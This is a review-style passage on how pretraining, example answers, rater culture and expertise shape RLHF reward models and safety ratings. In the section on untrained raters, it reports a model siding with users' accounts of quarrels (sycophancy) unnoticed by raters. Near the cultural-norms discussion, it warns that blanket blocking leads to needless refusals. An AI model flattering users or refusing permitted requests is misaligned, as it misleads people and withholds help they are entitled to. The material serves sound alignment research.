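Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, did the reverse of Ali and colleagues' experiment by keeping the ratings the same and changing the starting model. They built reward models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma using the same preference pairs and settings. Each reward model scored every item in its vocabulary as a one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

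The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual freedom and achievement, and the Gemma-based ones to words about love and relationships. An earlier comparison used two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The Llama-based model's top answers were variations of "Freedom", and the Gemma-based model's were variations of "Love". The researchers found the same tendencies in Llama and Gemma before any reward training, and traced them to the versions trained only on pretraining text.

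More ratings weakened the starting model's influence. The gap between the two models was widest at the start of reward training, shrank over about the first third, and then stopped shrinking. When the researchers varied the amount of data, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more. In a further test, 100,000 pairs didn't close the gap between Qwen and the other two models. NVIDIA's whole HelpSteer3 dataset is less than half that size. One-word answers are a crude measure of values, but by this measure, many public datasets are too small to override what a model learned from its pretraining text.

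Pretraining has a second effect through the penalty in the last step of RLHF. Suppose the starting model is 100 times as likely to advise the user to stay with their parents as to take the job abroad. With the earlier score gap of +0.80 in favour of going and a penalty strength β of 0.1, the trained model recommends the job by 30 to 1. If the developer sets β to 0.5 instead, the same ratings multiply the odds of going by only about 5, and the model still recommends staying by 20 to 1.

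### What the developer's examples contribute

Before collecting ratings, developers usually train a model to imitate example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four Llama and Qwen models through this stage and the preference training after it. At intervals, they had each model answer 550 questions on 11 contested topics and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral.

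The example answers had a large and early effect. One set, WildChat, consists of real conversations with a chatbot that often declined to take sides. Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on it raised the share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, and most of the change came in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca, a synthetic set, raised the share of neutral answers by only 1 point and the share of supportive answers by 15.

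Preference training usually changed the model's positions much less. On abortion, immigration and climate change, most shifts were 13 points or smaller, though one of the three algorithms raised support for climate action by 27 points. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small shifts to the standard preference datasets. The chosen and rejected answers in these datasets take nearly the same mix of positions, so the pairs teach the model little about which position to take. When they built pairs whose answers differed in values, preference training did change the model's positions, by an amount that depended on the algorithm.

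Raters can only choose between the answers they are shown. If both answers to the job-abroad question advise staying, even a pool made up entirely of group A can't teach the model to recommend going. Its members can only reward the kinder or clearer way of advising the user to stay. Ali and colleagues avoided this problem by having their model answer from opposing points of view, so they may have found a larger effect of raters than they would have with an ordinary dataset. A developer that wants a more diverse rater pool to affect its model's ethics also needs to show raters answers that differ ethically.

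### Whose opinions do reward models favour?

Companies disclose little about their raters, so some researchers have instead compared finished reward models with the opinions of different groups. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) examined seven open reward models, mostly with data from 2024. For each of 493 American survey questions, Elle converted a reward model's scores for the possible answers into percentages and compared them with the percentage of people in each of 60 demographic groups who chose each answer.

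How closely a reward model matched people overall depended mainly on the model. But the order of the groups, from closest match to weakest, was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 (1 would mean an identical order). The closest match was with people from the American South with less formal education. Telling a reward model which group to answer for hardly improved the match.

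A reward model that gives all the options similar scores will produce nearly equal percentages, so it will resemble any group whose members are evenly divided. That could put the same groups at the top for every model, whatever the raters believed. A model's resemblance to less-educated Southerners therefore doesn't show that they rated the training data.

*Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) used a measure closer to what raters do. It took answers that people around the world had scored in PRISM, a dataset with more than 1,500 participants, and counted how often each of nine reward models preferred the same answer as the person. Depending on the reward model, the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement was 8 to 16 percentage points for religion, 4 to 8 for ethnicity, 3 to 8 for location and 1 to 6 for gender. The gap may be larger for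 religion than for gender partly because religion was split into ten categories, some of them tiny, and gender into only three. The highest and lowest scores tend to be further apart when there are more groups and some are very small.

Li and colleagues suggest that the gaps arise because labelling work is concentrated in certain regions. That is a guess, since they had no data on who rated the answers used to train each reward model. Their better evidence comes from two reward models built on the same Mistral base with different preference data. The religious gap was 15 points for one and 10 for the other, so the base model can't be the only cause. But the two datasets may have differed in prompts and answers as well as raters.

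The same researchers showed that a developer can change the pattern without recruiting anyone. They retrained two reward models to give similar scores to answers written from the viewpoints of different groups. For the Gemma-based model, the average gap between groups fell from 5.9 to 3.4 points, but its score on a standard test of ordinary chat also fell, from 94 to 89.

### How to isolate the raters' share

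To separate the influences on a model's values, researchers have to change one and hold the others constant. Audits can't do this, because they start with finished models that differ in several ways at once.

| What changes | What stays the same | What the comparison measures | Who has done it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Preference pairs and training settings | Mainly pretraining text | Christian and colleagues |
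| Example answers | Pretrained model and training settings | Developer's choice of examples | Bhatia and colleagues |
| Written instructions to raters | Raters, answers and starting model | Developer's instructions | None of the studies above |
| Raters | Answers, instructions and starting model | Raters | Ali and colleagues, in part |

The missing experiment on instructions matters because instructions can hide the raters' influence. If a developer tells all raters to prefer neutral answers, liberals and conservatives may give the same ratings even though they disagree about the ethical question. Ali and colleagues gave all their raters the same short definitions of each dimension, so their results can't show how much a long rulebook would have narrowed the gaps.

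A stronger test of how raters affect a model would have both groups rate every answer. Researchers would draw several separate samples of raters from each group and train a model on each sample's ratings, so that they could compare differences between the groups with differences between samples from the same group. People from both groups would then judge the models without knowing which was which. Running the test with two sets of instructions would show whether the raters still influence the model when the instructions change.

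Researchers can't randomly assign people to a culture or a political outlook. Americans and Germans on Prolific differ in language, income and reasons for doing the work, as well as in their values, and any of these could affect their ratings. Pay and instructions are easier to study because researchers can assign them at random.

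## How does cultural background change what raters call harmful?

Ali and colleagues found no significant difference between American and German raters, but that doesn't show how raters from Egypt or Vietnam would judge the same answers.

Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, covered a much wider range of countries by reanalysing ratings that other researchers had collected. They searched the papers of nine conferences for the terms "culture", "dataset" and "safety", followed citations from well-known datasets, and found 1,062 candidate records. Only eight were datasets that recorded both the raters' demographics and where they came from. Many of the other candidates may not have contained ratings, so eight out of 1,062 probably understates how often rating datasets include this information.

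### Measuring the effect of culture

Saakyan and colleagues grouped countries using the Inglehart-Welzel map, which places countries by their people's answers to the World Values Survey. One axis runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as tolerance of minorities and a say in politics. Countries with similar answers form a cultural zone. Guatemala and the Philippines both belong to the Latin American zone.

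To separate culture from other influences, the researchers used a multilevel model, which splits each rating into parts:

rating = overall average + effect of the rater's zone + rater's own strictness + harmfulness of the item + noise

The researchers first fitted the model without the raters' zone to measure the variation between raters, since some people call almost everything harmful and others almost nothing. Then they added the zone. If people in one zone are stricter than people in another, the zone explains part of that variation, and less is left over for individual strictness. They did the same with age, gender and ethnicity, and finally combined these with the zone in one model to see whether the zone still helped to predict ratings.

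It did in six of the eight datasets. Two of those six, CulturalFrames and D3, have no record of the raters' ethnicity, so the zone may partly stand in for it. The table shows how much of the variation between raters each kind of information explained on its own.

| Dataset | What people rated | Demographics | Cultural zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | AI-generated images | 8.9% | 2.6% |
| CulturalFrames | Stereotypes in AI-generated images | 4.4% | 18.4% |
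| PRISM | Their own chatbot conversations | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| DICES-990 | Chatbot conversations | 7.4% | 7.6% |
| NLPositionality | Hate speech | 10.5% | 1.7% |
| D3 | Offensive comments | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| CREHate | Hate speech | 5.6% | 0.4% |
| Severity | Kinds of harmful content | 1.6% | 3.3% |

Both columns average about 5%, which is a small effect. If zone accounts for 5% of the variance in strictness, the typical gap between two raters from the same zone is still about 97% of the gap between two raters picked from the whole pool. The zone average also depends heavily on CulturalFrames, where raters from each culture judged a separate set of images, so differences between the images could look like differences between the raters. Without that dataset, the zone average falls to 3.2%.

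However, this model only measures whether people in one zone are stricter overall. If two zones were equally strict on average but objected to different things, the model would show no effect of culture. To learn which answers will offend people, a developer has to compare the zones item by item.

### Items that only one culture calls harmful

For the item-by-item comparison, Saakyan and colleagues sorted people into four larger groups, according to whether their values were traditional or secular and whether they were survival or self-expression values. They estimated the probability that most people in each group would call an item unsafe. An item counted as culturally sensitive if it was more likely than not that a majority in exactly one group would call it unsafe. A developer whose rater pool lacked that group would mark the item safe.

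One such item was a comment asking how many more decades the Roman Catholic Church would need to "wise up". All five raters from traditional, self-expression countries called it harmful, and none of the eight from secular, self-expression countries did. Another comment wished Uganda well in fighting back against homosexuality. Eleven of the 15 raters from secular, self-expression countries called it harmful, compared with one of the five from secular, survival countries.

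In the six datasets with enough overlapping ratings for this analysis, an average of about 10% of items were culturally sensitive. That figure is a share of all items, including harmless ones, and it combines the effects of leaving out different groups of countries. In D3, the largest dataset, 289 of the 4,453 items drew objections only from the traditional, survival group, and 12 only from the secular, survival group. A developer would therefore mislabel 6.5% of the items by leaving out traditional, survival countries, compared with 0.3% by leaving out secular, survival countries.

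The 10% figure also depends on a lenient cutoff of 50% probability. The share fell to about 3% with a cutoff of 70%, and to 0.4% with a cutoff of 90%.

Chance probably accounts for some of the sensitive items, because a group needed only three ratings to be included. Suppose 30% of the people in each of two groups would object to an item, and three people from each group rate it. The study's formula would count the item as culturally sensitive about 17% of the time, usually because two people in one group objected and nobody in the other did. Most of the datasets had far more ratings per item, which makes such accidents rarer. Shuffling the raters between the groups and recounting would show how many of the sensitive items are due to chance.

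### Can language models fill the gaps?

If recruiting raters from every culture is expensive, a developer might ask a language model to guess the missing raters' answers. Saakyan and colleagues tried this with four models on 7,119 items from three datasets. They trained two small models on some of the ratings and prompted two others, Gemini-3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, to imitate people from each of the four groups.

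On two of the three datasets, the models did better than a rule that always answers "unsafe". They didn't reliably beat it on D3, the only dataset with ratings from all four groups. All four models were small or low-cost and well behind the best available by late 2026, so stronger models might do better.

Language models may be more useful for finding the items that need a wider range of raters. The researchers trained two models to tell culturally sensitive items in D3 from items that every group considered safe. The better one scored 0.72 on F1, a measure that combines missed items and false alarms. This is only slightly better than the 0.67 that labelling everything sensitive would score, and models trained on D3 didn't work on the other datasets.

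### Individuals differ more than countries

D3 comes from an earlier study, *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023), which also examined why cultures disagree. Davani, Díaz and colleagues asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate social media comments from 0 (not offensive) to 4 (extremely offensive). Average ratings were lowest in Oceania and in a region made up of China and some of its neighbours (both 0.80), and highest in the Arab region (1.19). Giving half the raters a definition of offensive language narrowed the regional differences but didn't remove them.

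Ratings varied much more between people within a country than between countries or regions. Individual differences explained 39.5% of the variance, country 2.9% and region 0.7%. Some of the individual variation must come from how people use a five-point scale. The raters also completed a questionnaire on six moral concerns, and Davani and colleagues describe two of these as mediators of the regional differences: care, which is about avoiding harm to others, and purity, which is about avoiding physical and spiritual degradation. Regions differ in how much their people care about harm and purity, and people who care more call more comments offensive, which accounts for part of the gap between regions.

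Individuals' moral concerns predicted their ratings even after the researchers accounted for their country's average. Someone who scored one point above their country's average for care, on a five-point scale, rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. The estimated effect of the country's average was larger, at 0.27 points, but it was not statistically significant and was very imprecise because there were only 21 countries. It is therefore unclear how much a country's shared concerns add. The raters may also have been unusually similar across countries, since they all had to read and write English well.

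Experiments with language models support the emphasis on individuals. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict how individual raters would score a text for qualities such as politeness, offensiveness or safety. Giving the model a rater's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions a little, but giving it an ID number that let it learn the rater's habits improved them much more.

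The demographic details helped the model mainly when a rater's combination of them was unique in the data, because the model could then use it to identify the rater. They made almost no difference for raters the model hadn't seen before. All the raters were in the United States, so the experiment didn't test nationality. Orlikowski and colleagues also point out that effects of identity are easier to find when the text is about that identity, as when Black and white Americans rate anti-Black language.

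A model that relies on group labels can also stereotype people. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, asked seven models to answer World Values Survey questions the way 1,000 real respondents had. Giving GPT-5.1 a person's demographic profile slightly raised the correlation between its answers and the person's own, from 0.58 to 0.61. But for 81% of the people, the model's answers were closer to their group's typical answers than their own answers were. The equivalent figure among real people is about 50%.

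Country may matter more for values in general than for ratings of offensive comments. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compares ten commercial models' answers to 47 survey questions with those of 50,116 people in Europe and Israel. A person's country explained how closely the models' answers matched theirs about as well as 15 demographic characteristics combined, and using both explained more than using either alone. The paper also describes a long dispute among social scientists over whether values vary mainly within nations or between them.

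### What this means for recruiting by nationality

If a developer recruits raters by nationality quota, most of the variation in their ratings will still come from differences between individuals. To get a range of moral outlooks, it could give applicants a values questionnaire, like the 36-statement one Davani and colleagues used, and recruit people with different answers. Saakyan and colleagues consider this costly and hard to scale, but each rater would only have to complete it once and may go on to rate hundreds of answers.

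Nationality may also be a poor measure of cultural background. Saakyan and colleagues note that workers with more than one nationality may report the one that earns them the most. In DIVE, zones based on country of birth predicted ratings better than zones based on nationality, and in PRISM, country of birth predicted them slightly better than country of residence. The researchers recommend recording where raters were born or have lived longest if a developer can't ask about values or cultural identity directly.

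Quotas by country are still useful for questions that require local knowledge. Someone in Lagos may share all the moral concerns of someone in Singapore but not know that Singapore bans e-cigarettes.

### How many raters does it take to include a small group?

Even when a pool of raters includes every group, some items may not be rated by someone from each group. Suppose a group makes up 5% of the pool and the developer assigns raters at random. The chance that none of its members rates a given item is 0.95 to the power of the number of raters per item. That chance is 86% with three raters, as in CulturalFrames, and 19% with 32, as in DIVE. The developer would need 59 raters per item to get it below 5%.

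One person from the group is not enough to estimate its view, either. Saakyan and colleagues required at least three ratings from a group, and a random sample of 32 raters would include fewer than three members of this group 79% of the time.

Instead of leaving this to chance, a developer can reserve one of the three rater places on every item for the group, but the group then supplies a third of the ratings instead of 5%. For a dataset of 10,000 items, its members would have to do 10,000 ratings, compared with 1,500 under random assignment, and they might get tired of rating recipes and spreadsheets. It makes more sense to reserve places only on items where the group is likely to see something that others miss, although the weak results for automatic screening suggest that people from the group will have to help pick those items.

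### How a mixed pool can still be biased

Developers can mistake the norms of a dominant culture for neutral ones. *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) describes a test designed to expose this mistake, with 6,448 prompts from six places in Asia. One prompt shows a picture of a clock and asks whether to give it as a present. In Chinese, "giving a clock" sounds almost the same as the phrase for attending a funeral, so the gift is taboo. A rater who doesn't know this will see nothing harmful in the question or in an answer that recommends the clock. Parrish and colleagues argue that existing safety tests miss such cases partly because test makers filter out regional disagreements to reach a global consensus.

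The dominant culture can also be non-Western. Davani and colleagues compared the ratings they collected with scores from Perspective API, a widely used commercial tool for detecting toxic comments. The scores matched the judgements of Latin American and Arab raters best, and those of raters from Oceania and the Chinese region worst. The researchers suggest this is because companies hire so many crowdworkers in poorer countries. If so, websites in North America may be moderating comments by standards their users don't share.

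Raters may also be prejudiced against other groups. Four of the five raters from secular, survival countries who saw the message about Uganda didn't call it harmful. They may have read the question differently from other raters or had little sympathy for gay people. Recruiting more raters who share a prejudice may make the pool more diverse, but it also gives that prejudice more weight in training.

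In *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of AI-generated images, raters judged how harmful an image was to themselves more consistently than how harmful it was to others. It might therefore help a little if developers asked raters only about harm to themselves and included the people a text insults among the raters. But that would make it harder to protect anyone who isn't a rater.

Small samples make a few people stand for an entire culture. *VideoNorms* (2025), a test of how well models understand social norms in videos, used three Chinese and three American raters, all in their twenties with a bachelor's degree. In *JuICE* (2026), which tests whether models notice cultural errors, 13 of Bangladesh's 14 raters were men, and ten of the 14 were 24 or younger. Samples like these may be enough to check facts about food or festivals, but they would be a poor basis for deciding what Bangladeshis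 think a daughter owes her parents.

The variance figures from Davani and colleagues give a rough idea of how many raters a developer needs from each country. Differences between individuals accounted for about 11 times as much variance as differences between countries and regions combined. So if a developer recruits one person per country, over 90% of the variation between countries' ratings will reflect which individuals it happened to recruit. Averaging the ratings of 11 people per country reduces that share to about half.

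Many raters who represent a country no longer live there. *CARE* (2025), a dataset of preferences about culturally specific answers, used native speakers of Chinese, Arabic and Japanese, most of them international students. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) used raters who lived mainly in the United States, Britain, Australia and other English-speaking countries. They had to have spent at least five of the past 15 years in the country they represented. Before rating, they answered questions about celebrities' origins to bring that country's culture to mind.

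Country of birth predicts ratings, so emigrants probably keep some of the outlook they grew up with, but they may still judge differently from people at home. The difference could be large for the job-abroad question, because people who left home to study or work have made a similar choice themselves. A developer that recruits its Indian raters in London could therefore get different answers to that question than it would from raters in India.

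### The philosophical case for diverse feedback

González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* that varied feedback makes a model more reliable as well as fairer. Their argument doesn't depend on culture having large average effects, so it gives developers a reason to use a varied pool of raters even though those effects are small.

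Their argument draws on philosophers of science such as Helen Longino and Paul Feyerabend. No single person has all the relevant knowledge, so the quality of a group's conclusions depends on whom it includes and how it handles their values. People also find it hard to notice an assumption that everyone around them shares until someone objects to it. What people notice depends partly on their position in society. For example, primatologists used to explain social hierarchies mainly through the behaviour of males, and the active role of females became clear only when more women entered the field. By the same reasoning, one rater who knows about the clock taboo contributes more than ten more who don't.

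González Barman and colleagues, following the philosopher Heather Douglas, argue that nobody can keep moral values out of a search for the truth. Deciding whether there is enough evidence to call an answer safe, for instance, depends on how bad it would be to get it wrong. Letting in more values need not make the result less objective, they argue, because objectivity can mean taking a balanced position across a range of values, or reaching a conclusion through open discussion among people who differ.

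Raters ordinarily work alone, and the developer combines their choices without any such discussion. A rater who objects to the clock can record a preference, but the others never learn why and will make the same mistake next time. So the argument supports changing how raters work as well as who is recruited. González Barman and colleagues propose that raters with different perspectives discuss and revise their judgements, especially when they disagree widely at first.

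### Should a model follow a culture's norms?

Even if a developer recruits a large and varied pool of raters in every country, some of them will support norms that the developer or other raters consider unjust. If most people in a country see nothing wrong with the message about Uganda, the developer has to decide whether its model should treat the message as harmless there.

The people of a country have to live with a model's answers, and a foreign company has no mandate to reform their customs. This is a good reason to defer to local norms on matters like the clock, where doing so does little harm, but a weaker one when a norm harms people who had little say in it. Davani and colleagues warn that defining harm by a culture's values can conflict with fairness to marginalised groups within that culture. Gay Ugandans, for example, are as much a part of Ugandan culture as anyone else, but a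 majority of Ugandan raters may not represent their views.

But developers who overrule norms they dislike may be imposing their own culture's norms. González Barman and colleagues recognise this problem and ask who would get to define the range of reasonable views. They want to keep sexist and racist values out of the instructions to raters, and suggest the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a boundary because many countries already accept it, at least in law.

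Such a boundary excludes some extreme positions but leaves many disputes open. The Declaration doesn't mention sexual orientation, although its ban on discrimination is open-ended. It protects both freedom of expression and freedom of religion, so both sides of an argument about the comment on the Catholic Church could cite it. It also can't settle whether someone should turn down a job abroad for their parents' sake.

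In cases like these, a model can consider a norm without enforcing it. *NORMCRAFT* (2026) presents a system that generates cultural norms to guide a model's advice, and recommends treating them as expectations that apply only in some contexts. Users should be able to explain their circumstances, dispute a norm and refuse advice based on it. In the job-abroad case, the model could explain that many families would see leaving as neglect, and help the user talk to their parents, without telling the user to stay.

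Ordinary preference pairs are badly suited to teaching a model the difference between reporting a community's norm and endorsing it. If a rater chooses the answer that advises staying, the developer can't tell which the rater was doing. The developer would have to ask about the two separately, much as Parrish and colleagues ask raters to judge safety and cultural appropriateness separately.

If a developer blocks an answer everywhere whenever one culture objects, the strictest culture on each topic sets the rule for everyone. In D3, this policy would block 485 comments that only one group found offensive, including the criticism of the Catholic Church. Saakyan and colleagues warn that the policy could lead to censorship and needless refusals, and they prefer adjusting a model to the place where people use it. Local adjustment limits the effect of one country's norms on other countries, but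 it still applies the majority's norm to users who may reject it. Because people within a country differ so much, the model should give more weight to what a user says about their own situation than to where they live.

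## When should experts do the rating?

Someone rating answers to ethical questions may need knowledge of a field, knowledge of a community's norms or skill in moral reasoning, and few people have all three. When developers pay for experts, they usually mean people with professional qualifications, such as doctors and lawyers. Knowing that a clock makes a bad present in China is also a kind of expertise, but there is no formal qualification for it.

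Suppose a user has taken an antidepressant for a year, feels dishonest about hiding it from their partner, and asks whether to stop taking it tomorrow. A rater without medical knowledge might rate highly an answer that praises the user's honesty and encourages them to stop, because it sounds warm and principled. A doctor would know that stopping suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms, and would reject the answer whatever they thought about honesty between partners.

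Another user asks which flowers to send to a Jewish colleague whose mother has died. Most raters would judge the answers by their tact and choice of flowers. A rater who grew up in a Jewish family would probably know that flowers aren't customary and that food or a donation would be more welcome.

Skill in moral reasoning matters when an answer gives a bad argument for a conclusion the rater likes. An answer to the question about a friend's benefit fraud might say that reporting it is pointless because the state loses billions to fraud anyway. A rater used to testing arguments would notice that the same reasoning excuses almost any small theft.

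### What untrained raters miss

People who tell a chatbot about a quarrel usually describe it from their own side, and the chatbot can comfort them without agreeing about who was to blame. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, tested whether raters notice the difference between comforting and agreeing. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 answer roughly 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. Two raters from a university counselling programme rated 60 of the answers, and 94 American adults on Prolific rated the same 60 and 30 more.

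The untrained raters often failed to notice when an answer endorsed the user's view of events. In the 30 cases where both trained raters marked a form of endorsement, a majority of the untrained raters marked it in only 18 (60%). They did better with comfort, at 86%, but they often saw it where the trained raters agreed there was none.

Overall ratings didn't reveal the problem either. Across the full set of answers, the model endorsed users' views more when told to reply as a friend than as a therapist. The untrained raters found the two versions about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. Training a model on such ratings would do little to stop it from taking the user's side.

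With only 30 cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The trained raters also came from the same programme and may share its assumptions. Even so, their agreement, corrected for chance, fell from 0.80 on comfort to 0.69 on offering a new perspective and 0.40 on endorsement, the judgement closest to ethics.

### Do professionals agree with each other?

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI answers to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions and addiction. The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes practising with the rating guide and discussing their differences. Each then rated every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including correctness, empathy and possible harm.

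Differences between the answers accounted for only about 27% of the variation in the psychiatrists' ratings. The rest came from differences between the psychiatrists themselves and from measurement error. For individual factors, the share ranged from 9% to 30%, and researchers usually call anything below 40% poor. The psychiatrists disagreed more about answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts (0.60 points from the average) than about answers on ADHD (0.46).

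In interviews, the psychiatrists gave coherent reasons for their ratings. Expert A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone, and was generous if it couldn't. Expert B worried that a safe but cold answer would make the person close the chat and not seek help again. Expert C stressed the user's culture, and wanted the chatbot to say that it was an AI and not a professional. When rating how clearly the answers acknowledged such limits, C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. A gave 170 answers a 4, and C gave 163 of those a 2.

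Jafari and colleagues argue that the average of these ratings matches no psychiatrist's view. They doubt more discussion would help, because someone would have to give up a defensible position.

This may matter less for preference pairs than for scores. The study's measure of agreement is lower when one rater is consistently stricter than the others. If C marked every answer two points below A, they would still prefer the same answer in every pair. But C gave nearly every answer the same mark for acknowledging limits, so C would rate most pairs as ties, and A's preferences would decide them.

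*Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026) offers some support for this. In that study, clinicians compared answers from two models without knowing which model wrote which, and they agreed more on safety than on overall preference. Jafari's psychiatrists, who scored answers one at a time, agreed less on harm than on how well an answer showed listening. The two studies also used different answers, so the rating method may not be the only reason their results differ.

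OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers involving serious mental health situations, and agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable. How good that agreement is depends on the share of answers that were undesirable. If half were, raters who labeled half the answers undesirable at random would agree 50% of the time, and the agreement corrected for chance would be 0.42 to 0.54. If only a fifth were, random labeling at that rate would produce 68% agreement, and the corrected figure would be 0.09 to 0.28. OpenAI calls the agreement fair but doesn't publish the share of undesirable answers.

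### Can experts explain their own judgements?

Many developers now ask experts to write rubrics, which assumes that experts can put their standards into words. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with business proposals in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*. As with ethical questions, there is no answer key for whether a business idea is original or useful. Nine experts from language-technology research and the IT industry scored proposals that AI systems had generated from patents, and later filled in a questionnaire about their background, criteria and reasoning.

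For each expert, the researchers adapted a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to predict that person's scores, and they tested the models on 438 proposals in total. The best of four methods predicted the exact score 23% to 46% of the time, depending on the expert. With one of the methods, giving the model an expert's own criteria in addition to their background made the predictions worse for seven of the nine experts.

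The experts may have relied on things they couldn't describe. They also wrote down their criteria after scoring, so they may have been rationalising. A small model may have made poor use of the extra text, and a stronger one might do better.

The model's average accuracy was 33% to 36% for technical validity, specificity and market size, but 4% to 10% for originality, customer need and competitive advantage. Lin and colleagues say the last three are harder because they depend on outside knowledge or values. Market size doesn't fit this explanation well, since judging it also requires outside knowledge.

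About three months later, the experts scored some proposals again. 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. These percentages would fit a sample of just eight scores, so they are weak evidence of how much experts change their minds. A developer could measure this for its own raters by repeating a few old items in later batches.

### Sending each question to the right expert

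A doctor may be a reliable judge of advice on antidepressants and an unreliable one of advice on mourning. Standard RLHF ignores this and treats every rating as equally reliable. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, changed the formula that connects scores to choices so that a rater's reliability can vary from one pair to the next. With k for reliability, it becomes:

P(a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−k(r₁ − r₂))

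A rater's k measures how reliably they choose the better of two answers. If answer 1 is better by one point, a rater with a k of 2 chooses it 88% of the time, while a rater with a k of 0.2 chooses it only 55% of the time. The training algorithm should therefore send each pair of answers to the rater with the highest k for that pair.

Daniels-Koch and Freedman tested ways of choosing among four simulated raters, each reliable in a different part of a task. The raters compared attempts to balance a pole on a cart or to make a simulated figure walk. When the algorithm chose raters at random, the average final scores were 396 for balancing and 259 for walking. When it always asked the most reliable rater, the averages rose to 756 and 890, although the balancing results varied widely between runs.

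These gains are an upper estimate, because the researchers told the algorithm how reliable each rater was. A developer would have to estimate this from real people's ratings. Some pairs also require more than one kind of expertise. If one answer gives better medical advice and the other shows more respect for a family's customs, neither a doctor nor a member of the community may be reliable on the whole comparison. The researchers tried to avoid such pairs by showing raters similar attempts. This worked best when they also chose pairs for which the reward model's predictions were uncertain.

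The formula assumes that raters share the same true scores and differ only in how often they make mistakes. That assumption can fail on ethical questions, because two raters can each judge the job-abroad question with perfect consistency and still disagree about what children owe their parents. An algorithm that estimated reliability from consistency alone would send more questions to a fanatic than to someone who found the questions difficult.

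### Are moral philosophers moral experts?

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether anyone can be more reliable than others on moral questions. C. D. Broad wrote in 1940 that moral philosophers have no information about right and wrong that the public lacks. A. J. Ayer thought moral judgements express attitudes and can't be true or false, so there would be no moral facts for an expert to know.

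Peter Singer challenged both in a 1972 article, "Moral Experts", and returned to the argument in *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism* (Singer, 2015). He argues that moral philosophers are less likely to get confused because they understand moral concepts and the logic of moral argument. They also check whether people's beliefs are consistent. For example, most people think it would be seriously wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to save an expensive pair of shoes, yet they don't condemn someone who fails to save a child in a poor country at a similar cost.

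Singer accepts that people shown such a conflict can resolve it by giving up either belief. Similarly, an ethicist could show a developer that its ratings of two answers rest on incompatible principles, but deciding which rating to change would take a further moral judgement.

Most philosophers seem to agree with Singer. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, found that the vast majority believe in moral expertise and think that philosophical training helps people acquire it. They disagree about what it consists of, and they have an obvious stake in whether it exists. In *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*, Archard (2011) rejects several familiar objections to philosophers' moral expertise, including that they disagree too much among themselves. Archard objects instead that moral theories ultimately rest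 on common-sense morality, which ordinary people already understand.

### Do philosophers resist irrelevant influences?

Skilled moral judgement shouldn't depend on the order in which someone reads two cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that order affected professional philosophers about as much as other people. They designed a larger experiment, reported in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, to give philosophers a better chance of resisting this effect. It compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy to 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

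Each participant judged two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar. One was Switch, in which someone diverts the boxcar onto a side track, where it kills one person. The other was either Push, in which someone pushes a hiker into the boxcar's path, or Drop, in which someone pulls a lever that drops a person into its path. Participants were more likely to give both cases the same moral rating if they read Switch second.

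| Participants | Cases | Same rating, Switch first | Same rating, Switch second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
| Everyone | Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |
| Philosophy professors specialising in ethics | Either pair | 26% | 56% |
| Other philosophers | Either pair | 42% | 52% |

The order effect looked larger for ethics specialists than for other philosophers, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Philosophers as a whole were no less affected than non-philosophers, and the sample was large enough to detect even a small difference in most of these comparisons. Making half the participants wait 15 seconds before answering and telling them to consider other versions of the case didn't reduce the effect either.

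Wording mattered even more. In one scenario, a disease threatened 800 people, and participants chose between saving 200 for certain and taking a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Across this and a similar scenario, 79% of philosophers took the gamble when the options described how many would die, but only 32% did when the options described how many would be saved. The figures for non-philosophers were 83% and 43%.

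These experiments test how stable people's judgements are, which is only part of expertise. A philosopher whose judgement changes with the order of two boxcar cases might still spot a bad argument about benefit fraud. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports that later studies have confirmed the order effects, but that researchers have tested only a handful of such influences on moral philosophers.

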